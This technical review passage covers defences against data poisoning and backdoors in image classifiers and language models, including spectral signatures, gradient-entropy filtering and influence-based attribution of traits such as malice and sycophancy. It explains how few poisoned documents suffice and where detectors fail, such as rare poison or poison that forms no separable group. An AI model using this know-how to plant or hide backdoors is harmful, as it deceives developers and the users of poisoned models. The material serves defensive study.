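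The poisoned share in these tests was between 10% and 33% of a class. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) distinguish the poisoned share of one class from the poisoned share of the whole dataset. If a dataset has ten equal classes and an attacker moves 1% of it into one of them, the poisoned examples make up about 9% of that class. Splitting the data by label before clustering therefore makes the poisoned examples a much larger share of the group being clustered.

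### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method gives each example a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Within each label, it subtracts the average activation vector h̄ from every example's vector and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. This direction is the top singular vector, or first principal component. The score of example i is

((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².

An example 9 units from the average along v scores 81, and an example 1 unit away scores 1. The auditor removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could plausibly have planted, and retrains the network.

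Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In their main tests, one round of removal left at most 7 poisoned images when they had added 500 to a class, and up to 57 when they had added 250. In the case with 57 left, the backdoor had worked on only 74% of test images before the removal, so the poisoned images may have had less in common for the method to find. After retraining, the backdoor worked on 2.0% of test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

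The method depends on the poisoned group being far from the clean one, and an attacker may be able to prevent that. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports tests with 100 poisoned images in a class of 800, a large share. The method flagged about 135 images in each test, but in most tests none was poisoned. The poisoned images hardly differed from the clean ones in activation space.

### Why rare groups disappear

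Even a group that is very far away can be too small for the method to find. Suppose poisoned examples make up a share ε of a class and their average lies at distance Δ from the clean average. Tran and colleagues' derivation shows that they add

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

to the variance along the line between the two averages. Let the background variance be 1 and Δ be 10 standard deviations. A poisoned share of 5% adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75, so the variance along that line is nearly six times the background. A share of 0.1% adds only 0.10.

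An added variance of 0.10 is too small for the method to detect. In real activations, ordinary differences such as topic produce far more variance in some directions than in others, so the direction of highest variance will reflect one of those differences. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, with 100,000 examples and 4,096 numbers in each vector, random sampling alone would make the largest measured variance about 1.45, and the method would pick a direction that reflects only sampling noise.

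Tran and colleagues also prove that their method works whenever Δ² is at least 6/ε, in the same units. This guarantee requires a share of at least 6% when the distance is 10 standard deviations, and a distance of about 77 standard deviations when the share is 0.1%. They did not look for the best possible constant, so the method can work somewhat below these limits.

When poisoned examples are rare, even a detector that finds most of them can still flag mostly clean examples. If 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 90 poisoned examples and 999 clean ones.

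How much false positives matter depends on what the auditor wants to do. A developer who only wants a safer model can delete all 1,089 flagged examples and lose 1% of the clean data, which is a small loss. The ten poisoned examples the detector missed are a greater concern. An investigator who wants to know who planted the poisoned examples has to read all 1,089, and can't accuse a contributor just because the detector flagged one of that person's examples.

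### Tests with unpoisoned controls

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10. It included runs with no poisoned images and repeated each condition with five random starts. Tamang also modified activation clustering to flag the smaller cluster only if that cluster makes up at most 35% of its class.

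On the X-rays, clustering caught more than 99% of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate tested and flagged nothing in the clean runs. Results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent.

| Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Poisoned images caught by clustering | AUC of spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 92% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 33% | 96% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.55 |

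In the last row both methods failed, although the backdoor worked on 97% of test images. Clustering probably failed because of the 35% rule, since neither half of an evenly split class is small enough to flag. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral score failed, but the formula suggests a reason. The average of the class lies at distance εΔ from the clean group and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. When 9% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned group is ten times as far from the average as the clean group. When half is poisoned, both groups are equally far from the average, so the squared distance can't distinguish them.

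The fall in AUC from 0.93 to 0.81 is less serious than it looks, because Tamang ranks each image within its own class and then compares the ranks across all ten classes. If a third of the target class is poisoned, a perfect detector puts those images in the top third of their class, but the top third of every clean class gets the same ranks. This limits the AUC to about 0.85.

The clean CIFAR-10 results show that a single run can be misleading. The five runs used the same data and differed only in their random start. Clustering flagged nothing in three of them, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. An auditor who saw only one of those two runs could have concluded that about 3% of a clean dataset was poisoned.

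### When the outputs are free text

A language model's training data has no class labels. A fine-tuning example is a prompt and an answer, and almost every answer is different, so the examples can't be split by class before clustering. The poisoned share therefore stays as small as it is in the whole dataset, and the clusters mostly reflect topic and length. Comparing cluster sizes is less informative, because nobody knows how evenly a clean dataset would split. The retraining test can't be used, because it depends on the removed examples getting a different label.

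Language models also tend to separate ordinary groups more sharply than classifiers do. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and their method still found the poisoned examples instead of splitting the class by digit. They suggest this was because the training task didn't require the network to tell the three digits apart. Next-token prediction favours models that distinguish sources and registers, so a poisoned group is harder to pick out among the many distinct but harmless groups.

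The auditor also has to choose which tokens to take activations from. Averaging over a whole document helps to detect differences in register, but it can hide a short trigger. If the activations at 5 tokens in a 1,000-token document shift by 10 standard deviations, the document's average shifts by only 0.05 standard deviations.

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested both activation methods on three models that write Python code from a description. The poisoned examples paired ordinary descriptions with insecure code and contained no trigger. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

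F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for clustering. On clean data, one version of clustering wrongly flagged 61% of the examples. Attacks can succeed with far less than 20% of the data poisoned. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on code models succeeded every time with 1% poisoned, although those attacks did use triggers.

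For spectral signatures, part of the explanation may be that Improta took the activations from the encoder, the part of the model that processes the description. The descriptions in the poisoned examples were ordinary, so there was little to make their activations differ from those of clean examples.

A text-only method did better than either. Improta ran a program that searches code for known security weaknesses without using a model. It reached an F1 of 0.40 when 5% of the data was poisoned and 0.70 when 20% was. The program could find these examples because the insecure code was visible in the text. When nothing in the text looks wrong, text-only methods fail as well. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and tried several text anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. Most found no poisoned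 examples, and the best F1 was 0.378.

### Filtering by gradients

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, developed a filter for fine-tuning data that needs neither labels nor clusters. For each example, it computes the gradient of the loss for the model's output layer, which converts the final vector into a score for every token. This gradient is a large table of numbers. A singular value decomposition rewrites such a table as a sum of simple patterns, and each singular value σ gives the strength of one pattern. GradSentry uses part of the table, keeps the 16 largest singular values, divides each by their total to get shares p, and computes

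entropy = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln 16.

The result is 0 if a single pattern makes up the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With four patterns (ln 4 in place of ln 16), shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.12, and shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. Poisoned examples tend to have higher entropy. If the entropy scores form two peaks, GradSentry sets its threshold at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, it uses 0.7.

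Zhao and colleagues compared it with two other filters, CUBE, which clusters activations, and GraCeFul, which clusters gradients. They used four question-answering datasets and four kinds of attack on Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the examples poisoned. They also ran each filter on completely clean data.

| Filter | What it uses | Recall | F1 | Share kept when all data is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Clusters of activations | 98–100% | 0.31–0.71 | 73% |
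| GraCeFul | Clusters of gradients | 89–100% | 0.94–1.00 | 79% |
| GradSentry | Each example's own gradient | 100% | 0.70–1.00 | 97% |

The activation-based filter missed very few poisoned examples, but its F1 was 0.40, which at full recall means that only about a quarter of the examples it removed were poisoned. The clustering filters also got worse when the share of poisoned examples was very small or above one half. GradSentry scores each example separately and caught every poisoned example when they made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data.

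Its false alarm rate varied widely between datasets. On clean data, it wrongly removed 0.06% of the examples in two datasets and 10.6% in a third. At these rates, the 99,900 clean examples in the earlier calculation would produce about 60 or 10,600 false alarms. An auditor would need to measure the rate on clean data of the same kind before trusting any flag.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to the two things a model has to learn from a poisoned example, the normal task and the response to the trigger. A simpler explanation is that high entropy may partly reflect a long answer. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one pattern for each predicted token, so if the loss covers only the answer, a two-token answer can produce at most two patterns. In all four attacks, the poisoned answers were longer because they ended with the same added phrase containing a malicious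 link. Scoring clean examples with equally long answers would show how much of the entropy is due to length.

GradSentry scores the examples before fine-tuning begins, so its score describes how an example would change the model rather than a trace left by training on it.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models, as is usual, but keeping the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger.

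The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples an attack needed.

These were simple backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The number of poisoned examples needed may well differ for other behaviours, but the result is strong evidence that the number matters more than the percentage.

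Detectors have only been tested on much larger shares of poisoned data. The smallest share in GradSentry's tests was 1%, about 6,000 times larger than 0.00016%. Zhao and colleagues did not test pretraining data. Tran and colleagues' 250 images were 0.5% of their dataset. Attack studies already use smaller shares, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) includes experiments below 0.1%.

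If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's corpus contained roughly 155 million documents. With such a small share of poisoned documents, Tran and colleagues' guarantee would apply only if the poisoned group were about 1,900 standard deviations from the clean documents. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 1.5 million clean documents. The false-alarm rate would have to be below about 2 in a million for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

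A developer who only wants to stop the attack has an easier task, because they don't need to find every poisoned document and might accept losing 1% of the corpus. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant more documents, but that takes more effort and creates a larger group to find.

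### When no group stands out

Some poisoned data doesn't form a group that a filter can separate. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoned data can get through filters even under conditions that favour the defender. In some tests, the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was for. When a detector flags nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

The auditor can also examine the trained model instead of the examples. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's activations on unlabelled prompts before and after fine-tuning, and uses a sparse autoencoder to separate changes in meaning from changes in style. When 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the method distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000. The harmful behaviour didn't appear in the models' output until more than 7.5% of the data was poisoned. The approach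 resembles Minder and colleagues' subtraction of the base model. An auditor can use it to detect that something is wrong with a model, but not to identify which examples caused the problem.

An auditor without the training data may not have the original model either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tune a different public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the normal behaviour without the backdoor. Haselhorst et al. then run other prompts through both models and look for those whose activations differ most.

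One test model had a backdoor that responded to extreme enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, and rated the ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most related to the backdoor come first. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A developer can use the prompts at the top of such a list to guess what the trigger might be and, if they have the corpus, search it for similar text.

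## Tracing a behaviour back to training data: gradients against activations

A model can give a wrong answer about plant imports even if nobody put anything in its training data to cause it. An auditor who has the data will want to know which documents led to the answer. The auditor could test a document by removing it, retraining the model, and measuring how much less likely the wrong answer becomes. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's leave-one-out effect in this way. Retraining a large model once per document is impractical, so attribution methods use substitutes. Gradient methods try to estimate the result of the experiment, while activation methods measure how closely a document resembles the answer and treat the resemblance as a sign of influence.

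### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model. Suppose a document z counts for slightly more in training, by an amount ε. Training then ends at slightly different parameters, and the behaviour changes with them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the rate of change as

influence of z = −∇φ(θ) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

Here θ stands for the finished model's parameters, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the loss on the wrong answer. The formula has three factors:

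- ∇L(z, θ) is the loss gradient on the document. Training on z pushes the parameters in the opposite direction.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of curvatures that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from θ. It shrinks the push in directions where the other documents resist it.
- ∇φ(θ) is the rate at which the behaviour changes as each parameter moves.

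At the end of training, the gradients of all the documents add up to zero. Giving document z extra weight ε makes the sum nonzero, and the parameters θ must change by −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) per unit of ε to bring it back to zero.

A model with two parameters shows why the curvature matters. Let ∇φ be (1, 1), and let documents A and B have the gradients (4, 0) and (0, 1). If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the influences are −4/10 = −0.4 for A and −1/1 = −1 for B. Both are negative, so giving either document more weight lowers the loss on the wrong answer and makes that answer more likely. B has more influence, even though A has the larger gradient, because the rest of the data constrains the first parameter more tightly. Removing one document from a training set of n corresponds to ε = −1/n, so with 1,000 documents, removing B would raise the loss on the wrong answer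 by about 0.001.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which isn't true of language models. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would also have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use a compressed approximation. Kowal and colleagues estimate theirs from 5,000 training examples.

### The gradient dot product

A cheaper score leaves out the curvature. A training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, so it changes the loss on the answer by about −η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn, the method on which many others build, adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training:

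score of z = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(answer, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ).

A high score means that training steps on z would have made the answer more likely. The score is still an estimate of a change, but it treats training as plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step and carries momentum from one step to the next.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this mismatch matters in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* To find an example's true effect, they left it out of one training step, repeated the rest of training and recorded the change in loss. They compared the true ranking of examples with the ranking from a method that follows the whole course of training but assumes plain gradient descent. For GPT-2, the rank correlation was 0.37–0.48, depending on the learning rate, and rose to 0.73–0.84 when they rewrote the method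 for AdamW. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

In tests on small image classifiers, the remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between an example and the end of training. Estimates are therefore likely to be least reliable for documents seen early in a long pretraining run.

### Similarity of activations

An activation method needs no gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, describe two simple versions. One takes the last token's hidden state in the final layer, and the other averages the hidden states of all tokens. Both compare a document's vector with the answer's using a dot product.

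An activation score, like a probe's score, could be as high for a plant health law passed after training ended as for one in the corpus. An auditor can also compute a gradient score for the new law, but that score would estimate the effect of adding the law to the training data. Neither score tests whether a document was in the training data, so an auditor using either one needs a list of documents already known to have been in it.

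### From influence to projection

Kowal and colleagues connect the two kinds of method. They first change what the influence function measures. An answer contains many incidental words, and attribution to its exact tokens tends to find documents that share those words. They choose a direction v in the activations of one layer instead, such as the weights of a probe, and measure the behaviour as

f(x) = v · a(x),

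where a(x) is the activation vector on a test prompt x. The influence of a training example on f is what they call Concept Influence. An auditor could take v from a legislation probe and ask which examples made the model's activations on a prompt more like those on legislation.

The next step is to simplify the formula until no parameter gradients remain. By the chain rule, a parameter gradient equals an activation gradient multiplied by the transpose of the Jacobian J, the matrix of how fast each activation changes with each parameter. So ∇f(x) is J(x)ᵀv and ∇L(z) is J(z)ᵀg(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations on z. The table shows the derivation for an example with prompt p and answer y, where y′ is the model's own answer to p.

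| Step | Score | What the step gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | −∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z) | |
| Replace H with the identity | −v · J(x)J(z)ᵀg(z) | The resistance of the other training data |
| Replace J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity | −v · g(z) | The test prompt, and how far it and the example depend on the same parameters |
| Replace −g(z) with a difference in activations | v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)] | The effect of each activation on the loss |
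| Drop the model's own answer | v · a(p, y) | What the model would have written without this training |

The identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus signs, which give the direction of the effect. The score in the fourth row is the projection difference, and the score in the last row is plain projection, which they call Vector Filter.

They describe the simple scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but this overstates how close the two are, because the derivation replaces J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity. That assumes the effect of training on one example carries over fully to another. If the model processed a recipe and a question about import rules with entirely separate parameters, J(x)J(z)ᵀ would be zero and training on the recipe could not affect the answer to the question. The next step rests on a rough argument that training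 pulls the activations from those on the model's own answer towards those on the training answer, so the change from the first to the second should point roughly the same way as −g(z).

The last step, subtracting the projection of the model's own answer, can change how documents rank. For example, document A projects at 0.8 along v, and the model's own answer to its prompt projects at 0.5. Document B and the model's own answer to its prompt both project at 0.9. Plain projection ranks B first, but the projection difference ranks A first, at 0.3 against 0, because training on B would mostly teach the model to do what it already does.

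Plain projection is also what a linear probe computes. The derivation therefore starts with an estimate of a document's effect on the model and ends with a measurement of what kind of text the document is.

### Screening data with persona vectors

Kowal and colleagues took the two scores that take little compute from work on persona vectors, which are directions associated with a character trait such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One way to build such a direction, used in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), is to collect pairs of answers to the same question, one with the trait and one without, and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. Because both answers in a pair address the same question, its topic doesn't affect the difference.

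In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to predict which fine-tuning data would give a model an unwanted trait. They computed the projection difference for each example using the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without training on it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) projects the model's average activation onto the same sort of direction at every training checkpoint. This can show that a model is changing, but not which examples are responsible.

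Fine-tuning a model towards different traits can shift its activations in similar directions. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 copies of a Qwen model, each fine-tuned towards a different trait, by how their average activations shifted from the original model's. One common direction accounted for about half of each shift. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, even those for opposite traits. A projection onto the direction of one of these shifts would partly measure how much fine-tuning had changed the model in general.

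### Removing data and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. They used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with wrong solutions. Half the examples in each dataset were harmful and the rest were harmless.

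They scored every example with each method, removed the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned the model again, and had a language model rate its answers for malice or sycophancy from 0 to 100. They also trained on only the highest-scoring examples. Because they retrained the model, these experiments test actual influence, at least for groups of examples.

Every method found examples whose removal changed the model. For malice in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The projection scores beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, which are close in subject to the questions that revealed the malice. They did much worse on the mathematics data, where plain projection sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Projection scores measure resemblance to malice, so they work poorly on wrong sums, which don't look malicious.

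The ranking of the methods varied with the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already slightly sycophantic, so subtracting its own answers mattered more. In Llama, direction-based methods, including plain projection, did better than ordinary influence functions.

A small part of the data could account for most of the harm. Qwen scored about 1 for malice after fine-tuning on all the insecure code data, but about ten times as high after training on only the most influential examples.

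The cheap scores are much faster. The table gives the time to score 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain projection | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |

At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with plain projection and 13 days with an influence function. The times for the two slow methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Most of the extra time for the projection difference is spent generating the model's own answers.

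Another experiment used real data, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2–3% were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of conversations that plain projection rated safest, the model again scored 67 for instruction following but 0.8 for malice.

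These results support low-compute screening when the harm is visible in the text, although the comparison had no text-only baseline. Harmful examples also made up half of each synthetic dataset, an unusually large share. A developer looking for a few hundred harmful examples among millions would face the same problem of false alarms as one looking for poisoned examples.

### Rankings that disagree

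The methods rank documents differently, which suggests that they don't all estimate the same thing. Kowal and colleagues found that the three methods based on a direction agreed more with each other than plain projection or the projection difference did with influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same curvature and the same training gradients, yet their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets. The choice of what to attribute can therefore affect the results as much as the approximation method does.

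Schoenegger and Roth made a much broader comparison. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks, which gave 35 fine-tuned models. They used 12 methods to score 1,000 random training documents per fine-tuned model. Four of the methods used gradients, three used the model's own activations or attention, two used separate embedding models, and three used only shared words.

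One test picked two documents at random and checked whether one method's scores predicted which of the two another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only pairs of methods of the same kind consistently exceeded 75%, though some of them fell below that on one task. On general instruction data, two gradient methods, one adjusted for the optimizer and one for curvature, reached only 56%. Among methods of different kinds, only word overlap paired with embedding models exceeded 65%, so gradient and activation scores predicted each other's rankings at most 65% of the time. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding models was negligible.

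Even these percentages may overstate how much the methods agree. For each answer, the test fitted a small model to predict one method's choices from the other's scores. That model could learn to reverse the scores, so a method that ranked every document in exactly the opposite order would count as a perfect predictor. This could explain why plain and curvature-adjusted gradients predicted each other well even though their rankings had almost no correlation on average.

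The study didn't retrain any model without the top documents, so it can't show which kind of method is right. The low agreement means an auditor can't use similarity of activations as a low-compute substitute for influence without checking it on the data in question. It also lets someone who wants to blame a particular document try several methods and report the one that ranks it highest.

### Form over content

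Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that gradients depend heavily on the form of an answer, so the low agreement doesn't mean that gradients capture meaning while activations capture appearance. The researchers rewrote the questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, four lettered options and JSON, a structured data format. With the resulting 35 datasets, they could change the task without changing the format, or the reverse.

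They measured the cosine similarity of gradients between datasets in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Gradients also vary within a dataset, which lowers the similarity between datasets, so they corrected for this:

corrected similarity = (average similarity between A and B) / √(average similarity within A × average similarity within B).

If the similarity is 0.10 between two datasets and 0.25 within each, the corrected value is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Different tasks in the same format scored close to 0.4. The same questions in different kinds of format, such as true/false and JSON, scored close to 0, about the same as datasets with nothing in common.

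The researchers also examined published selections from LESS, which uses gradients to choose fine-tuning data for a target benchmark. For each benchmark, LESS had selected the 5% it ranked highest from a pool of about 270,000 examples. For a multiple-choice benchmark, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the whole pool. The ratio was 2.4 for worked solutions on a benchmark that calls for step-by-step reasoning, and 1.9 for short answers on a benchmark that has short answers.

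The high scores for examples in a matching format may be accurate. Training on any multiple-choice question could make a model better at answering with a single letter, and Kim and colleagues accept that data in a matching format often raises benchmark scores. But a high attribution score doesn't mean that the examples share knowledge. If the model gives its wrong answer about plant imports as a bulleted list, gradient attribution may favour other bulleted lists, whatever their subject. Kim and colleagues tested short question-and-answer examples, so format may matter less for long pretraining documents.

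### Facts and style

Style matters more directly for studying subpopulations, because a register or dialect consists largely of style. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) compared how well several methods trace facts and style. They trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts, which are fairly uniform in style, and another on Project Gutenberg books, whose styles vary widely.

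Their method, DABGO, trains the model for ten steps to make a sentence it has written more likely and, from the same starting point, for ten steps to make that sentence less likely. It then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models. To check a ranking, the researchers took one training step on the highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed, in either direction. The table gives the average change in percent.

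| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2 | 9 | 43 | 43 |
| Shared words (BM25) | 159 | 68 | 76 | 104 |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 44 | 15 | 128 | 259 |
| Gradients (TrackStar) | 4 | 10 | 62 | 61 |
| DABGO | 134 | 77 | 98 | 471 |

For facts, a word search found the most influential single passage. For style, a word search did much worse, and DABGO led only when it selected many passages. The paper suggests that the influence of style is spread over many passages.

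A single training step is only a proxy for influence, so the Gutenberg model was also retrained without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for each of four sentences. Removing the passages DABGO chose raised the loss on those sentences the most, but four sentences are a small sample.

### Attribution to whole groups

If many passages share the influence, the auditor may do better to attribute a behaviour to a group, such as all the Victorian novels in the corpus. The direct way is to retrain without the group:

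effect of group A = (loss on the answer after training on everything) − (loss after training on everything except A).

A negative effect means the group made the answer more likely. A less compute-intensive alternative is to add up the scores of the group's members. Dagli and colleagues point out that both gradient and activation methods implicitly assume that individual effects add up.

Duplicates break the assumption that a group's effect is the sum of its documents' individual effects. Suppose a corpus contains 100 copies of a false statement and any ten would be enough for the model to learn it. Removing one copy changes nothing, so even exact leave-one-out scores would be zero for every copy and sum to zero, although removing all 100 would remove the behaviour.

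Sums also grow with the size of the group. A group of 10,000 documents with an influence of 0.001 each totals 10, while a group of 100 documents with 0.05 each totals 5. The total is useful for deciding whether to keep a source, but influence per document is more useful for choosing what to read, and it is 50 times higher in the smaller group.

The groups can come from clustering or a sparse autoencoder. Kowal and colleagues grouped fine-tuning examples by the features that fired on them and summed the influence within each group. They applied this to a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. The top groups were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking with ordinary influence functions, but about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime with Concept Influence. Removing whole groups and retraining also reduced malice more when the groups were chosen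 using Concept Influence.

Another method needs more compute and estimates the effect of single documents from the effects of groups. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's loss on one test example, and fit a linear model that predicts this loss from which training examples were in the subset. The fitted weights, called a datamodel, estimate how much each training example affects the loss on that test example.

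Datamodels can also reveal subpopulations. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) used them to compare two ways of training image classifiers. For each test image, the method took the list of weights under one procedure, subtracted the part it shared with the list under the other, and looked for the main directions in what remained. One of these directions picked out spiders on webs. Adding a web to random pictures confirmed the difference, raising confidence in "spider" by 15% on average under one procedure and by 1% under the other. The method grouped the spider pictures because the classifier depended on the same training examples for them, whereas clustering activations would group them because the model represents them similarly.

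Dagli and colleagues try to avoid the retraining. For each of up to 1,000 subsets of the training data, their method, STRIDE, learns a small adjustment, computed from a fixed model's activations, that shifts the model's predictions as if it had trained more on that subset. STRIDE then applies all the adjustments to a new answer and looks for a short list of documents that would explain their effects. In theory, it needs on the order of 600 subsets if only about 50 of 11.4 million documents matter.

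In tests on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, STRIDE predicted the effects of training on different subsets better than the strongest competing method and took less than a twelfth of the time. An activation method can therefore estimate changes in behaviour, not just resemblance between documents, if its designers fit it to the effects of training data.

### Recognisable groups with little influence

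A group is easier to recognise the further its activations lie from those of other text. Its influence on the model depends on its gradients, which are small for documents the model already predicts well. At the output, a token's gradient is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave it, provided the remaining probability is spread similarly over the other tokens. A token predicted at 99% therefore has an output gradient about a ninetieth as large as one predicted at 10%. Standard clauses make legislation very easy to recognise, but the model learns almost nothing more from them after the first few thousand laws.

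*Watch the Weights* (2025) gives a possible example from the fine-tuning of the open model OLMo. The method finds directions in the weight changes from fine-tuning and labels each one by subject. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled data, but none of the directions concerned politics. Mathematics made up between 4.8% and 7.7% of the data but only 1.5% of the directions. The model had apparently learned little from the mathematics data, since it solved 8.5% of the problems in a school mathematics benchmark, compared with 80.6% for a similar Llama model. The evidence is indirect, because the method could also have missed a real change.

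Conversely, training data can change a model's behaviour without looking related to it. The wrong mathematics solutions in Kowal and colleagues' experiments could make a model more malicious, although plain projection sometimes failed to find them. The lists of numbers that made one of Minder and colleagues' models express a love of cats are a more extreme case, because nothing in such a list suggests a cat. An auditor who clustered that data would have had no reason to examine the numbers more closely.

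### Finding the document behind an answer

Often the auditor only wants to know which document contains the information in an answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test for this in *DataDignity*. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and ideas, and continued pretraining nine public models on the articles and reworded versions of them. They asked each model questions that only the articles could answer. Each method ranked all the documents and succeeded if the right article, or a reworded version of it, was in the top ten.

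The collection also contained decoys that kept an article's topic and style but left out or changed the relevant facts. The researchers asked each question plainly and in four disguised forms, and compared two new methods with eleven kinds of text search.

SteerFuse needs no training. It approximates how much likelier an answer would become if a document's average activation vector were inserted while the model produced that answer. Each token has an output vector, which the model uses to compute the token's score. SteerFuse adds up these vectors for the answer's tokens, takes the cosine similarity between the sum and the document's activation vector, and combines the result with a text search.

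ScoringModel is a small network trained on known pairs of answers and articles. Its input is the model's activations, text embeddings or both. The researchers tested it on articles it had not trained on. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over the nine models.

| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
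| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by filler | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

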